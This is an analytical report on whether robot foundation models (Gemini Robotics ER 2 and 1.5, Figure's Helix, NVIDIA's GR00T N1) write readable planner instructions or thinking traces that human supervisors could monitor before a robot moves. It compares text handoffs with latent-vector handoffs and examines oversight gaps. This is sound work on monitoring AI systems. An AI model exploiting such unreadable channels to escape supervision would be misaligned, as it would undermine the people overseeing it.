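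ER 2 came out on July 30, 2026. It is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). ER 2 accepts text, images, video and sound, and outputs only text, including function calls that a developer's program carries out. Hansen and Xu describe it as handing movement to any VLA the developer chooses. It can also work without a VLA. In their demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, ER 2 called the robot's own functions for walking and moving its arm, and Spot fetched a popcorn snack.

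Much of the improvement is in judging when a step is done. In the first of two tests reported by Hansen and Xu, the model watched a video and placed each frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the second, it had to find the frame in which a key event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to tell when a robot has finished packing a jacket, but an error of about a second could make a cup of coffee overflow.

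The streaming version accepts at most one image per second, so the planner would be a poor substitute for the robot's fast control loops. If a glass slips and breaks between two images, the second image shows only the broken glass.

ER 2 also plans longer jobs. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The announcement doesn't specify how many of these decisions are instructions to the VLA. If a five-minute job included 200 instructions, one would arrive every 1.5 seconds, far too often for a person to approve each one. Software would have to check them and refer doubtful cases to a person.

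A single job can now involve several robots. Hansen and Xu show Apollo 2, a humanoid, working with a two-armed Franka robot, and write that such machines communicate through "a shared semantic understanding". It is unclear from that phrase whether the robots exchange sentences a person could read. If they do, a supervisor would have to follow more than one stream of messages, and an instruction that is harmless for one robot alone might be dangerous when another has its arm in the same box.

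Any developer can use ER 2 through Google's API, but Google DeepMind offers the VLA that accompanied it only to early-access partners. The public release of π0.5 can carry out instructions but doesn't write subtasks. In principle, a developer could use ER 2 to write the steps and π0.5 to carry them out. The instructions would pass through the developer's own program.

The newest release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, is a VLA, not a new planner. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it on November 10 as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. At the start of December, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page still listed a separate embodied reasoning model and gave each of the two "a specialist role". ER 2 was therefore still the current planner, and the division of work between planner and VLA was unchanged. The Google DeepMind product page describes whole-body balance and control of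 hands with 22 degrees of freedom, but not the network's architecture.

### What a developer sees of the planner's thinking

The instruction comes at the end of a longer piece of reasoning, which ER 1.5 and ER 2 can both write out as a thinking trace before they answer or call a function. For the London trip, that trace might show which city's weather the planner had looked up. Google DeepMind's own researchers can read such traces, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* prints a few. In one, the model reads a gauge by finding its main features and then doing the arithmetic. In another, it points to socks as it matches them into pairs.

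Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the models generate full thoughts but the API gives developers only a summary of them. Summaries are off by default, so developers see only the final output unless they turn summaries on. Even then, some requests return no summary, either because the model did little reasoning or because its thoughts took a form, such as images, that may have no text summary. Developers pay for every token of the full thoughts and can see how many there were.

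That page covers Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model underlying ER 2, but does not mention ER 2 itself. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation lists thinking as a supported feature of ER 2 and refers developers to the Thinking page for details. The same rules therefore almost certainly apply to ER 2, and they probably applied to ER 1.5. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, users complained that responses no longer included the models' thoughts. A reply confirmed the change and suggested a May preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returned summaries.

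A summary can still be useful. Google's API lists thoughts and function calls in the order they occur and can stream a summary while the model is still working, so a program could hold back the next call and show the summary to a person first. But developers have to request summaries. Google's own block-and-bowl example sets thinking to "low" and doesn't request them, so anyone who copied the code would see the function calls and the closing sentence but none of the reasoning that led to them.

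The summary is also less closely tied to the robot's movement than the instruction is. The planner's next call follows from its full thoughts, which the summary only describes. The summary could leave out the mistake about London, Ontario, and the robot would still pack the same clothes. Outside developers cannot test this by editing the thoughts. Each block of thinking comes with an encrypted record of the reasoning, and developers who manage the conversation themselves have to send the block back unaltered. But they can edit the instruction on its way to the VLA, for example by changing "rain jacket" to "parka", and see whether the arm reaches for a different garment.

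## Gemini Robotics 1.5: text written by the model that moves the robot

When the planner sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", Google DeepMind's VLA can write more text of its own before it moves the robot's arms. The company calls this embodied thinking and calls the model a Thinking VLA when this mode is on.

The text can describe single motions. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, one short piece of the jacket instruction is "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe". The VLA can carry it out directly, or first translate it into simple motions such as "move the gripper to the left" and "close the gripper". So even with thinking on, the text won't always include this level of detail.

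Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, gives an example that starts with a rule, one level above individual steps. A person asks the robot to sort laundry by color. The model first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and all other colors in the black one. It then chooses a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin, and a motion, such as moving the sweater closer to make it easier to pick up. A mistake in the rule could affect many garments, while a mistaken step might affect only one. Someone who spots a mistake in the rule can stop the robot before it sorts anything.

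### Apollo packs a bag

The most complete printed trace comes from Apollo, Apptronik's humanoid robot, as it packs objects into a white bag. Google DeepMind overlaid the text on snapshots of the robot. Each entry has two labeled parts, a "next step" and a "motion description".

At the start, the next step is "pick up the yellow tennis ball from the table with your left hand", and the motion description begins "left arm moves forward". A later entry repeats the step, but now the left arm moves backward and up while the hand makes a power grasp (the whole hand wrapped around an object).

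Once the hand has the ball, the next step changes to "put the yellow tennis ball in the white bag with your left hand". The model makes this change without a signal from a separate program that the grasp has worked. If the text moves on to the bag while the ball is still on the table, an observer can see that the model has wrongly treated the grasp as successful.

Apollo then reaches for a purple water bottle with its right hand. The bottle slips and lands near the left hand, and the next entry is an instruction to pick it up with the left hand. A person bending down to pick up the bottle would want to know that the robot's left arm was about to move. It is unclear whether they would have time to react, because Google DeepMind doesn't report the delay between the text and the movement.

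This thinking trace contains very little reasoning. It switches to the new step without mentioning that the bottle fell, so anyone reading the log would have to guess why the robot changed hands. Another thought quoted in the report, "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes", includes a purpose, but most of the Apollo text reads more like a list of commands.

Those commands are more specific than π0.5's subtasks. They specify which hand to use, the rough direction of each arm, the type of grip, and movements of the head and torso, with phrases such as "body turns left". Torso movements matter to a person standing beside a humanoid, because a turning torso swings both arms. The text still contains no distances, speeds or forces, so an arm that "moves slightly right" might travel one centimeter or ten.

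Some of the motion descriptions are about 30 words long. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a person would need seven or eight seconds to read one, and the robot could have finished the motion by then. The 13 words about picking up the tennis ball take about three seconds. A person could probably keep up with the next steps, but software would have to check the motion descriptions. Their phrasing is regular enough for a simple program to search for "left arm moves forward" while somebody is standing on that side.

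The stock phrases also suggest that software generated the training text from recorded arm positions, since human annotators probably wouldn't note every slight rotation of a wrist. Google DeepMind's description of its method doesn't cover how the text was produced. If the guess is right, the model learned both to describe a human operator's next movement and to make that movement from the same recordings. The text and the movement would then tend to agree even if neither depended on the other.

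### The instruction stays in view

The VLA appends its trace to the context window before it outputs an action. The context window is the sequence of text and images that the model works from. Appending adds to this sequence without removing anything, so the original instruction should still be there when the model produces the movement. In the notation used for π0.5, with z for the trace and ℓ for the instruction, that gives

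π(a, z | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ, z) × π(z | o, ℓ)

This equation applies the chain rule to the order of events that Google DeepMind describes, though the company doesn't print it. The first factor on the right still contains ℓ, whereas π0.5's movement stage gets only the subtask.

As in π0.7, a detail in the instruction, such as a request to keep the bottle's cap facing up, can therefore affect the movement without appearing in the trace. A supervisor can read the detail in the instruction but can't tell from the trace whether the model will act on it.

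Google DeepMind attributes the benefit of thinking to splitting a hard translation into two easier ones. The VLM backbone, which is good with images and language, turns the task into short steps, and the model then maps these "low-level language commands directly to robot actions". The more natural reading is that the original instruction remains available in the second stage, but training makes the model rely mostly on the short steps. Taken literally, the passage would mean that the second stage uses only the commands and the images, much as in π0.5. That would require something to hide the instruction, such as an attention mask, and the report doesn't mention one. Experiments would be needed to show how much the instruction still affects the robot's actions.

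Hidden features may also carry information that isn't in the words of the trace. If the VLA is a transformer of the usual kind, its features at the position of the word "left" also reflect the images and the instruction, and a movement module could use all of that. π0.5 probably interrupts this flow by making a second pass, but appending a trace to a running context does not interrupt it.

### What the report leaves out

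Google DeepMind credits part of the VLA's performance to a "novel architecture" but doesn't describe it. The model card at the end of the report lists the movements as continuous numbers, which suggests that the VLA, unlike RT-2, doesn't write them out as text. The card doesn't specify whether a separate module produces them, as the action expert does in π0.5, or what information such a module can use. The report describes the VLA as smaller than the planner and built mainly to output actions, but doesn't give its size.

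The method section doesn't give the rate at which the VLA writes new traces, or explain whether the arms wait for the text or carry on with the previous chunk in the meantime. These details would matter a great deal to a person with a stop button. Waiting would give that person a short pause in which to react, but if the arms carried on, the person would be reading about the next movement while watching the previous one.

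It is also unclear whether old entries stay in the context. If they do, the line about picking up the bottle with the right hand could help the model avoid repeating a failed attempt. Early mistakes could also persist: a model that once wrote "white clothes in the black bin" might keep following that line for the rest of the laundry. The product page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists an input limit of 32,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for old text, though camera images use some of it.

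### Thinking on and thinking off

Developers can turn thinking on or off when they run the model. Google DeepMind reports that it gives a "sizable improvement" in average progress on multi-step tasks.

With thinking off, the VLA outputs only numbers. A supervisor can still read the planner's broader instructions if a planner is attached, but when a person gives the request directly to the VLA, there is no text to read between the request and the movement. Apollo might still recover the dropped bottle with its other hand, but nobody would see the change of plan in writing first.

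The model may often run without writing text. The report labels results from the thinking mode "GR 1.5 (Thinking on)" but lists scores for short tasks under the plain name, so the robots in those tests probably wrote nothing. They still did well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the product page gives average progress of 0.83 on tasks like those in training and 0.70 on new tasks in new surroundings. Thinking also adds a delay, since a 30-word motion description takes at least 30 passes through the model before the movement can use it.

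The tests that paired the VLA with a planner are harder to interpret, because the report refers to the VLA only as "our VLA model" and doesn't specify whether thinking was on. The planner had already split the job into steps, so the VLA's own text may have added less than it did when the VLA worked alone. None of the three set-ups Google DeepMind compared on these long tasks isolates that effect. Relying on the planner and switching thinking off would remove the only text that names the hand about to move.

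### Who sees the trace

In the report, Google DeepMind's own researchers inspect the traces and write that they can use them to predict the robot's next steps. The company also says that users benefit from this transparency, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* lists it among the ways that thinking improves safety.

Access to the VLA has been limited from the start. According to the product page, the model is available only to partners in a private preview and outputs text as well as actions. A partner's software can therefore presumably receive the trace and display or save it. It is less certain that partners receive the full trace, because Google's public API returns at most a summary of the planner's thoughts, and none of the public pages about the VLA specify whether partners get the full text or a summary.

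The project description of Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, a public package for running and fine-tuning the Gemini Robotics models, doesn't settle this either. It lists tools for sending an instruction, detecting success and describing a scene, but doesn't mention a thinking mode or a trace. Most of the kit's functions work only for members of the company's trusted tester program. Someone who meets one of these robots in a warehouse will see the text only if the operator chooses to display it.

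### Later models

Google DeepMind has released several VLAs besides Gemini Robotics 1.5. Its On-Device models run on the robot's own computer, for use where the internet connection is slow or absent.

| Model | Date | Text from the VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | June 2025 | None; the only listed output is robot actions as numbers |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | September 2025 | A trace when thinking is on |
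| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | July 2026 | None; the only listed output is robot actions as numbers |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | July 2026 | Unclear; the launch announcement describes no trace |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The On-Device models are the clearest examples of models that move the robot without writing text. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists only numerical actions as output for the first version, which came out before the Thinking VLA. The second version could have included the thinking trace, because its developers based it on Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology and on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. It still outputs no text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) presents this as an advantage, arguing that a model restricted to physical actions avoids the usual risks of generated content. The drawback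 is that the model can't state in text which arm it is about to move.

The same model card recommends connecting the VLA to an embodied reasoning model to judge whether an action is safe in context. That would bring back the planner's written instructions. However, developers access ER 2 over the internet, and the On-Device model is meant for robots that may not have a connection. Unless the developer installs another planner on the robot, a robot working offline would go from the request to the movement without producing any readable text in between.

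It is less clear whether Gemini Robotics 2 writes text before acting. In the July 2026 announcement, Parada writes that it lets robots "reason through every movement". A year earlier, a similar phrase came with an account of text that the VLA wrote before acting. The 2026 announcement describes no such text and no thinking mode, and it assigns communication with humans to the planner, ER 2. The mode may still exist, since a launch post need not list every feature that carries over.

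Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, adds that the system "can explain its approach while performing an action" and that users can redirect it in everyday language. The name Gemini Robotics 2 covers both the VLA and the whole family of models, so the explanation could come from either the VLA or the planner. The planner seems more likely because its role includes talking to people. An explanation given during an action comes too late to count as a readable intermediate for that action. In Apollo's case, a person might hear about the left hand when it was already halfway to the bottle. The explanation could still help them decide whether to let the robot continue.

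The summary at the top of Parada's November announcement of Gemini Robotics 2.5 highlights dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds faster learning. Neither summary mentions written reasoning. A company that wants to build a monitor around the "next step" lines should confirm with Google DeepMind that the newer model still produces them and that the company's software will receive them before the arms move.

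## Helix: a single vector between two networks

In a February 2025 demonstration of Helix, a person told one of Figure's humanoid robots to "pick up the desert item". The robot chose its nearer hand and picked up a toy cactus. The network that interpreted the phrase passed a list of numbers to the network that moved the hand, without writing out a subtask. A system that writes subtasks could have displayed "pick up the toy cactus" first, so that a person who meant something else could stop the arm.

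### Two networks at two speeds

System 2, the slow part, is a VLM with seven billion parameters that runs on the robot. On each pass, it receives a camera image, the command, the pose of the wrists and the positions of the fingers. According to Figure, it condenses everything in the scene and command that matters for the task into one vector. It produces a new vector every 111 to 143 milliseconds.

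System 1 has 80 million parameters, about 1% as many as System 2. It receives the same kinds of images and robot readings as System 2 but processes them more often. It has its own image layers, which Figure trained beforehand entirely in simulation. An extra layer converts the vector from System 2 to the length that System 1 uses, and the converted vector is added to the input sequence alongside the image features. System 1 outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or about 22 to 29 sets of targets for each vector.

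The two networks run on separate graphics processors. System 2 keeps overwriting the vector in shared memory, and System 1 uses the latest one. If somebody nudges the cactus, System 1 can adjust from its own images without waiting for System 2. A new command doesn't affect the arms until System 2 has processed it.

With ℓ for the command, o for the observation (images and robot readings) and z for the vector, the two steps are:

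z = S2(o at an earlier moment, ℓ)

a = S1(o now, z)

The command appears only in the first line, so it can influence the movement a only through the vector. The written subtask has the same position in π0.5. This makes it easier to show that the movement depends on the handoff in Helix than in systems that write text. If a bottle of ketchup and a bag of cookies lie on a table, and the hand goes to a different one depending on the command, the vector must have made the difference, because nothing else that System 1 received differed. Figure reports that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects from clutter on commands of the form "Pick up the [X]". They could hardly have done so if System 1 ignored the vector, so the movement clearly depends on it, even though a person can't read it.

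### Training through the vector

Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each training example contains images, a command and the movement that the operator made. One round of training has four steps:

1. System 2 computes a vector from the images and the command.
2. System 1 computes a movement from the vector and slightly newer images. The time difference matches the delay on a working robot.
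3. The training program measures the gap between this movement and the operator's.
4. The program works backwards through both networks to find how each weight should change to make the gap smaller.

Figure calls the measure in step 3 a standard regression loss, without giving the formula. A common choice is the squared difference between the two movements. Whatever the exact formula, step 4 reaches System 2's weights, θ, through the vector:

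∂loss/∂θ = ∂loss/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

The three terms on the right are how much the loss changes with the movement, how much the movement changes with the vector, and how much the vector changes with the weights. Suppose one number in the vector is 0.5, and a slightly higher value would have brought the robot's hand closer to where the operator's hand went. Training then adjusts System 2 so that this number comes out a little higher in similar scenes.

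Figure describes no correction for System 2 other than from errors in the robot's actions. π0.5's training objective also penalizes predicting the wrong text. Helix's has no such term, so training doesn't penalize a vector that corresponds to no English phrase if the hand goes to the right place.

Passing words between the two networks would also have made this kind of training harder. A small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen word the same, until the model abruptly switches to another. Between these switches the slope is zero, so it doesn't show the training program how to adjust the weights. A vector changes smoothly, so even a tiny adjustment has a measurable effect on the movement.

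The resulting code is partly arbitrary. Imagine a vector with only two numbers, where (1, 0) leads to reaching for a cup and (0, 1) to reaching for a plate. Another training run could settle on the opposite arrangement, or on (0.6, 0.8) for the cup and (−0.8, 0.6) for the plate. System 1 would learn to use whichever code it received, and the movements would be identical. In general, if W is the layer that brings the vector into System 1 and R is any invertible matrix, then

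(WR⁻¹)(Rz) = Wz

Scrambling the vector with R doesn't change the output as long as the next layer unscrambles it. Training therefore doesn't push any single number in the vector to stand for "cup". The encoding may also change whenever Figure retrains the networks, so a decoder built for one version might fail on the next.

The vector could still be related to language. System 2 started as a VLM, whose features were useful for writing text, and some of the organization of those features may have survived the training on robot data, although nothing in that training protected it.

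### The words that go in

Helix handles text only as input. Figure added the commands in its training data after making the recordings. Software cut the video from the robots' cameras into clips, and for each clip a separate VLM answered a question beginning "What instruction would you have given the robot". These answers are hindsight labels, because the VLM could see how the movement ended before writing the command.

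During training, the label took the place of a user's command, so Helix learned to turn instructions into movements. It wasn't trained to write instructions. A label such as "pick up the cup" describes what an operator did in the recording, not what the robot will do next.

Developers can also train a model to produce similar labels, as Physical Intelligence did when it trained π0.5 to write subtasks. With 500 hours of labeled movement and a VLM, Figure had most of what it would need to train Helix to write the next step. Figure's write-up doesn't mention trying this.

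Speed may have been one reason Figure used a vector instead of text. If each token took as long as one of System 2's cycles, a five-token subtask would take 0.56 to 0.71 seconds. The delay would probably be shorter, because real systems can reuse much of the computation from the first token. Figure could also have had System 2 write a sentence while the vector controlled the arms. A person could read that sentence, but it could be wrong without affecting the movement.

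The labels may also omit an operator's reason for an action. If a person moved a plate to reach the cup behind it, the labeling model would probably write "pick up the plate", and Helix would learn to connect that phrase with that movement.

Text plays a larger part in Figure's original demonstration with two robots, which put away groceries together. Figure gave one robot the prompt "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right" and prompted the other to receive the bag and place it in an open drawer. Anyone who could see these prompts would know what each robot was supposed to do.

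Figure doesn't explain who or what wrote them. They were ordinary requests if a person typed them, but if a program wrote them after looking at the groceries, they would count as a readable intermediate, much like the instructions from Google DeepMind's planner.

### The percentage of task completion

Alongside the targets for the body, System 1 predicts what percentage of the current task is complete, a value that people can interpret directly. Figure added this output so that Helix could signal the end of a behavior, which makes it easier to run several behaviors in sequence.

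The progress percentage isn't a readable intermediate, because it is a number that System 1 produces together with the movement, not beforehand. It could still be useful to a program monitoring the robot. If the value stayed at 40% for a minute during a task that normally takes ten seconds, the program could alert a person. If it reached 100% while the cup was still on the counter, anyone who could see both would know the network had misjudged its progress.

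The completion percentage can't show which object or task is involved. It could read 70% whether the robot is picking up a knife or a plate. It probably measures progress on whatever System 2 took the command to mean, so a robot that picked up the wrong "desert item" could still report full completion.

The write-up doesn't explain how Figure set the target percentages for training. One simple method would be to use elapsed time, so that four seconds into a ten-second clip counted as 40%. The output would then mostly reflect how far a typical demonstration had progressed by that stage, and successful demonstrations would contain few examples of progress going backwards. The progress estimates for π∗0.6 drop after a mistake, but Figure gives no evidence that Helix's percentage does.

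The number can affect what the robot does next if software uses it to decide when to switch commands. Suppose a program waits for 95% before it replaces "pick up the cup" with "put the cup in the drawer". If the estimate reached 95% before the robot had picked up the cup, the robot would move an empty hand to the drawer. A log of the commands and percentages would show the switch, but not that the cup was missing.

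### Helix 02 and the layer underneath

The original Helix controlled only the upper body. In January 2026, Figure extended it to walking and balance, as *Introducing Helix 02* describes. System 1 now also uses palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and it outputs targets for every joint from the legs to the fingers.

A new network called System 0, with 10 million parameters, runs below System 1. It takes System 1's joint targets and the state of the body, and sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion while keeping the robot balanced. It replaced 109,504 lines of C++ code. An engineer could in principle read that code to find out how the robot would respond to a push, but has to run tests to find out with System 0.

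The handoff from System 1 to System 0 is easier to interpret than the one from System 2 to System 1. Each joint target is a physical angle or position, so a program could draw the pose that a full set describes. But System 1 replaces each set after five milliseconds, so a picture of the next pose would arrive far too late for a person to use. The picture also wouldn't show whether the hand was moving toward the bowl or the knife beside it.

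Figure now describes System 2's output as "a sequence of semantic latents", whereas the first Helix used a single vector. This could mean several vectors at once, or one after another during the task. Either way, the latents are numbers that System 1 turns into movement. "Semantic" refers to the content Figure believes they carry, such as a goal or an object, and doesn't mean that they contain words.

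The same write-up gives examples of what System 2 can now specify, including "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" and "Carry the bowls to the counter". These closely resemble π0.5's subtasks. But since the write-up states that System 2 produces latents, they are more likely to be commands from outside, or English descriptions of what the latents stand for, than text that the robot produces.

In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions by Figure's count. Figure doesn't specify which commands the robot received. If a person or program sent a new command for each stage, a supervisor could have followed those commands, but if the robot did everything from one opening request, the supervisor would have had nothing else to read during the four minutes.

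Later demonstrations kept the same design. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* reports that the robot learned to wipe surfaces, collect toys and turn off a television from additional data, with no new algorithms. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots made a bed together with "no message passing" and no shared planner, each adjusting to the other by watching it move. By contrast, the robots in the grocery demonstration had received separate prompts about who would hand over the cookies. A person in the bedroom would also have to watch the robots' movements, and would have less practice than the robots at predicting them.

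None of these write-ups describes Helix writing text, displaying a plan or saving a readable log, though Figure's engineers may well record commands and hidden features for their own use. The company's product page describes Helix as "designed to reason like a human", but mentions no written reasoning.

### Helix 2.5 may not contain a language model

Figure announced Helix 2.5 on September 17, 2026, after testing it in 30 rented homes that were not in its training data. The company's founder posted about four hours of video from these homes (Adcock, 2026). The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

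Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure started the new version from random weights and trained it first on Index, the company's dataset of human activity. Helix 02 had started from a pretrained VLM. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week.

With the earlier versions, a researcher could hope that System 2 could still write text, or that its features still resembled those of a public VLM. A network trained from scratch on human activity might lack both. It could have learned some language if the recordings came with narration or labels, but the reports by Fox and Tencent Technology don't cover this, nor do they mention text output or whether the network is still divided into System 2 and System 1.

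Commands may matter less in this version too. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, explains that Figure trained a separate set of weights for each of the three chores and kept each set fixed across all the homes. Someone who knew which set was loaded would know that the robot was going to make the bed, but not which corner of the duvet it would pull first or that it was about to step backwards. The robots sometimes backed up to correct their position, or walked round to the other side of the bed.

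Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Without the training on Index, the same design completed 35 trials. A trial counted as complete only if the robot finished the whole chore, such as putting all 13 to 15 toys in a basket. The time limit for that chore was one minute per toy. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (GeekPark, 极客公园, 2026) reports that Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, focused on the 183 failures. Zhao argues that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to handle new places. Tencent Technology's account doesn't break the failures down by cause. Google DeepMind could break down its robots' failures this way partly because its planner wrote instructions that people could check. With a latent handoff, it is harder to tell whether a robot left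 a toy on the floor because it didn't detect the toy or because it couldn't plan how to reach it.

### What the write-ups leave out

Figure has documented Helix in articles on its own website and has not published a technical paper. The articles on the original Helix and Helix 02 omit several details that an outsider would need to judge how readable the system could be:

- Figure gives no size for the original vector, and neither the number nor the size of the latents in Helix 02. Without these, nobody outside the company can calculate even an upper limit on what the handoff carries.
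- It doesn't name the open-weight VLM inside the original Helix. Researchers could otherwise study the public version for clues, although the robot training will have changed the weights.
- There is no test of whether System 2 can still answer a question in words after that training.
- For Helix 02, the article doesn't give System 2's size or speed, and it doesn't mention whether System 1 still predicts the percentage of task completion.
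- The original article reports no success rate for the thousands of objects that the robots picked up, so it is unclear how often they chose the wrong one.

An outside researcher would also need access to the vector. Neither article describes a way for a customer to record or replace it. Figure could run a simple test internally by saving the vector from "pick up the ketchup", inserting it when the instruction is to pick up the cookies, and seeing where the robot's hand goes.

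## GR00T N1: a language model whose words are never written out

NVIDIA released GR00T N1's weights in March 2025, together with training data and simulated tests. Anyone can download the model, run it and save every number that passes from its language model to the part that produces movement. Nobody outside Figure can record the equivalent vector in Helix. GR00T N1 also passes on a sequence of vectors, each with its own position in the camera picture or the text, rather than one summary vector.

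### From an instruction to 16 sets of targets

*GR00T N1* illustrates the model with the instruction "Pick up the apple and place it into the bottom shelf". The data takes the following path:

1. An image encoder turns the camera picture into 64 vectors.
2. A language model processes these vectors and the instruction together, as far as its 12th layer.
3. The features from that layer go to the action module, a diffusion transformer. It also receives the robot's joint readings and a block of random noise.
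4. In four flow-matching steps, the action module turns the noise into a chunk of 16 sets of movement targets.

Eagle-2, a VLM that NVIDIA built from existing open models, performs the first two steps. It has 1.34 billion of GR00T N1's 2.2 billion parameters. Most of the other 860 million or so are in the action module, which makes it about ten times the size of Helix's System 1. GR00T N1 produces a chunk in 63.9 milliseconds on an NVIDIA data-center GPU.

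A chunk lasts 0.13 seconds at the advertised rate of 120 sets a second. But NVIDIA recorded its own demonstrations at 20 sets a second, and at that rate a chunk would last 0.8 seconds.

The action module has no camera input of its own. If someone nudges the apple, the arm can't respond until the VLM has processed a new image, which it does about ten times a second. In Helix, by contrast, the fast network also processes camera images.

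### Why no sentence comes out

A language model writes a token by running its input through all its layers to an output layer, which scores every entry in the vocabulary. GR00T N1 takes its features from the 12th layer of its language model and skips the later layers. It never scores the vocabulary or picks a token, so it produces no text to log.

NVIDIA chose features from a middle layer because they made the model faster and the robot more successful than features from the final layer did. The model is faster because stopping early saves computation. The robot may succeed more often because the last layers of a language model specialize in choosing the next word, which is of little use for moving a hand.

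The training didn't reward writing either, because the loss in *GR00T N1* compares predicted movements with recorded ones and has no term for text, which serves only as an input. NVIDIA did have labels suitable for teaching the model to write, since annotators had marked short actions in its humanoid recordings, such as grasping, moving and placing, and grouped them into longer tasks. Physical Intelligence used labels of this kind to teach π0.5 to write subtasks.

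### Many vectors instead of one

The apple instruction has 11 words. If each word is one token, a robot with one camera passes on 75 vectors, 64 for the picture and 11 for the words, plus a few for the surrounding chat format. If each vector held 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers, like the hypothetical vector described earlier, the 75 vectors could hold at most 1.2 million bits.

The action module draws on these vectors by cross-attention, which means that positions in one network take a weighted average of features from another. For one position in the movement chunk, with n vectors available, the calculation is

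wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

sⱼ is a score for how relevant vector j is to that position, wⱼ is the resulting weight, and vⱼ is the content taken from vector j. Suppose there were only three vectors, with a score of 2 for the patch showing the apple, 1 for the word "apple" and 0 for a patch of shelf. The weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the output would come from the apple patch.

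A researcher can lay such weights over the camera picture as a heat map. If the map highlights a knife when the instruction was to fetch an apple, the researcher has a reason to look more closely. Helix passes on a single vector, so it offers no comparable map, at least at the handoff.

The map is coarse because its sixty-four vectors form an eight-by-eight grid. If the image spans a table 1.2 meters wide, each patch covers about 15 centimeters, so an apple and a knife lying against it would often share a patch. By the 12th layer, each vector has also picked up information from other positions, so the feature for one patch may partly describe its neighbors. There are also many maps, because each cross-attention block has its own weights for every position and denoising step.

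Even a sharp map would not show the purpose of the movement. A large weight on the knife could mean that the hand is about to grasp it or that the arm is steering around it, whereas the words "pick up the knife" would make clear which.

### Which parts NVIDIA froze

According to the training section of *GR00T N1*, NVIDIA froze the language part of the VLM, leaving its weights unchanged, and trained everything else, including the image encoder. The abstract is less specific, describing the two modules as "jointly trained end-to-end".

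The later versions changed both the VLM and the amount of it that robot training could alter:

| Version | Date | VLM | Frozen? | Text written before movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | March 2025 | Eagle-2 | Language part only | None |
| N1.5 | June 2025 | Eagle 2.5, with extra training in locating objects | Entirely | None |
| N1.6 | December 2025 | A two-billion-parameter Cosmos model | All but the top four layers in pretraining | None described |
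| N1.7 | April 2026 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Not stated in the launch article | None; the listed output is movement as numbers |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | None described; built on NVIDIA's Cosmos models | – | None described; predicts video frames |

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) includes a test of how much the instruction mattered. NVIDIA asked a GR-1 humanoid robot to put one of two pieces of fruit from a table on a plate. GR00T N1 consistently moved one fruit or the other, but it chose the right one 46.6% of the time, about the same as chance. N1.5 chose correctly 93.3% of the time.

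A bystander who had read N1's instruction would therefore have learned almost nothing about which fruit the hand was about to take. The movement depended on the VLM's features, which were the robot's only view of the table, but the action module could apparently find the fruit from the image vectors while making little use of the word vectors. Helix's write-up reports no comparable figure.

NVIDIA credits the improvement partly to freezing the whole VLM and simplifying the connection between its image encoder and its language model. N1's language model was already frozen, so the new step was freezing the image encoder too. Robot training may have pushed N1's image features away from what its language model had learned to use. However, N1.5 also had a better VLM, new synthetic data and an additional training objective, and the fruit test doesn't separate the effects of all these changes.

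A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the design. NVIDIA trained both architectures from scratch on simulated tasks that required following instructions. The success rate rose from 52.8% to 93.2% on one set of tasks and from 36.4% to 54.4% on the other.

In *GR00T N1.6* (2025), NVIDIA partly reversed its earlier approach by letting robot training change the VLM's top four layers. It also doubled the action module from 16 layers to 32. NVIDIA reports that more detailed subtask labels can help the robot follow language better, but not yet enough for robust generalization. These labels are again instructions for the model to follow.

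### "Reasoning" without a trace

NVIDIA's marketing for these versions could lead a buyer to expect written reasoning. NVIDIA announced N1.6 as an "open reasoning" model that uses Cosmos Reason, a VLM built to reason about physical scenes. ZK Research's *Nvidia aims to accelerate robotics R&D* calls Cosmos Reason the robot model's "long-thinking brain". For N1.7, NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* advertises "task and subtask-level reasoning".

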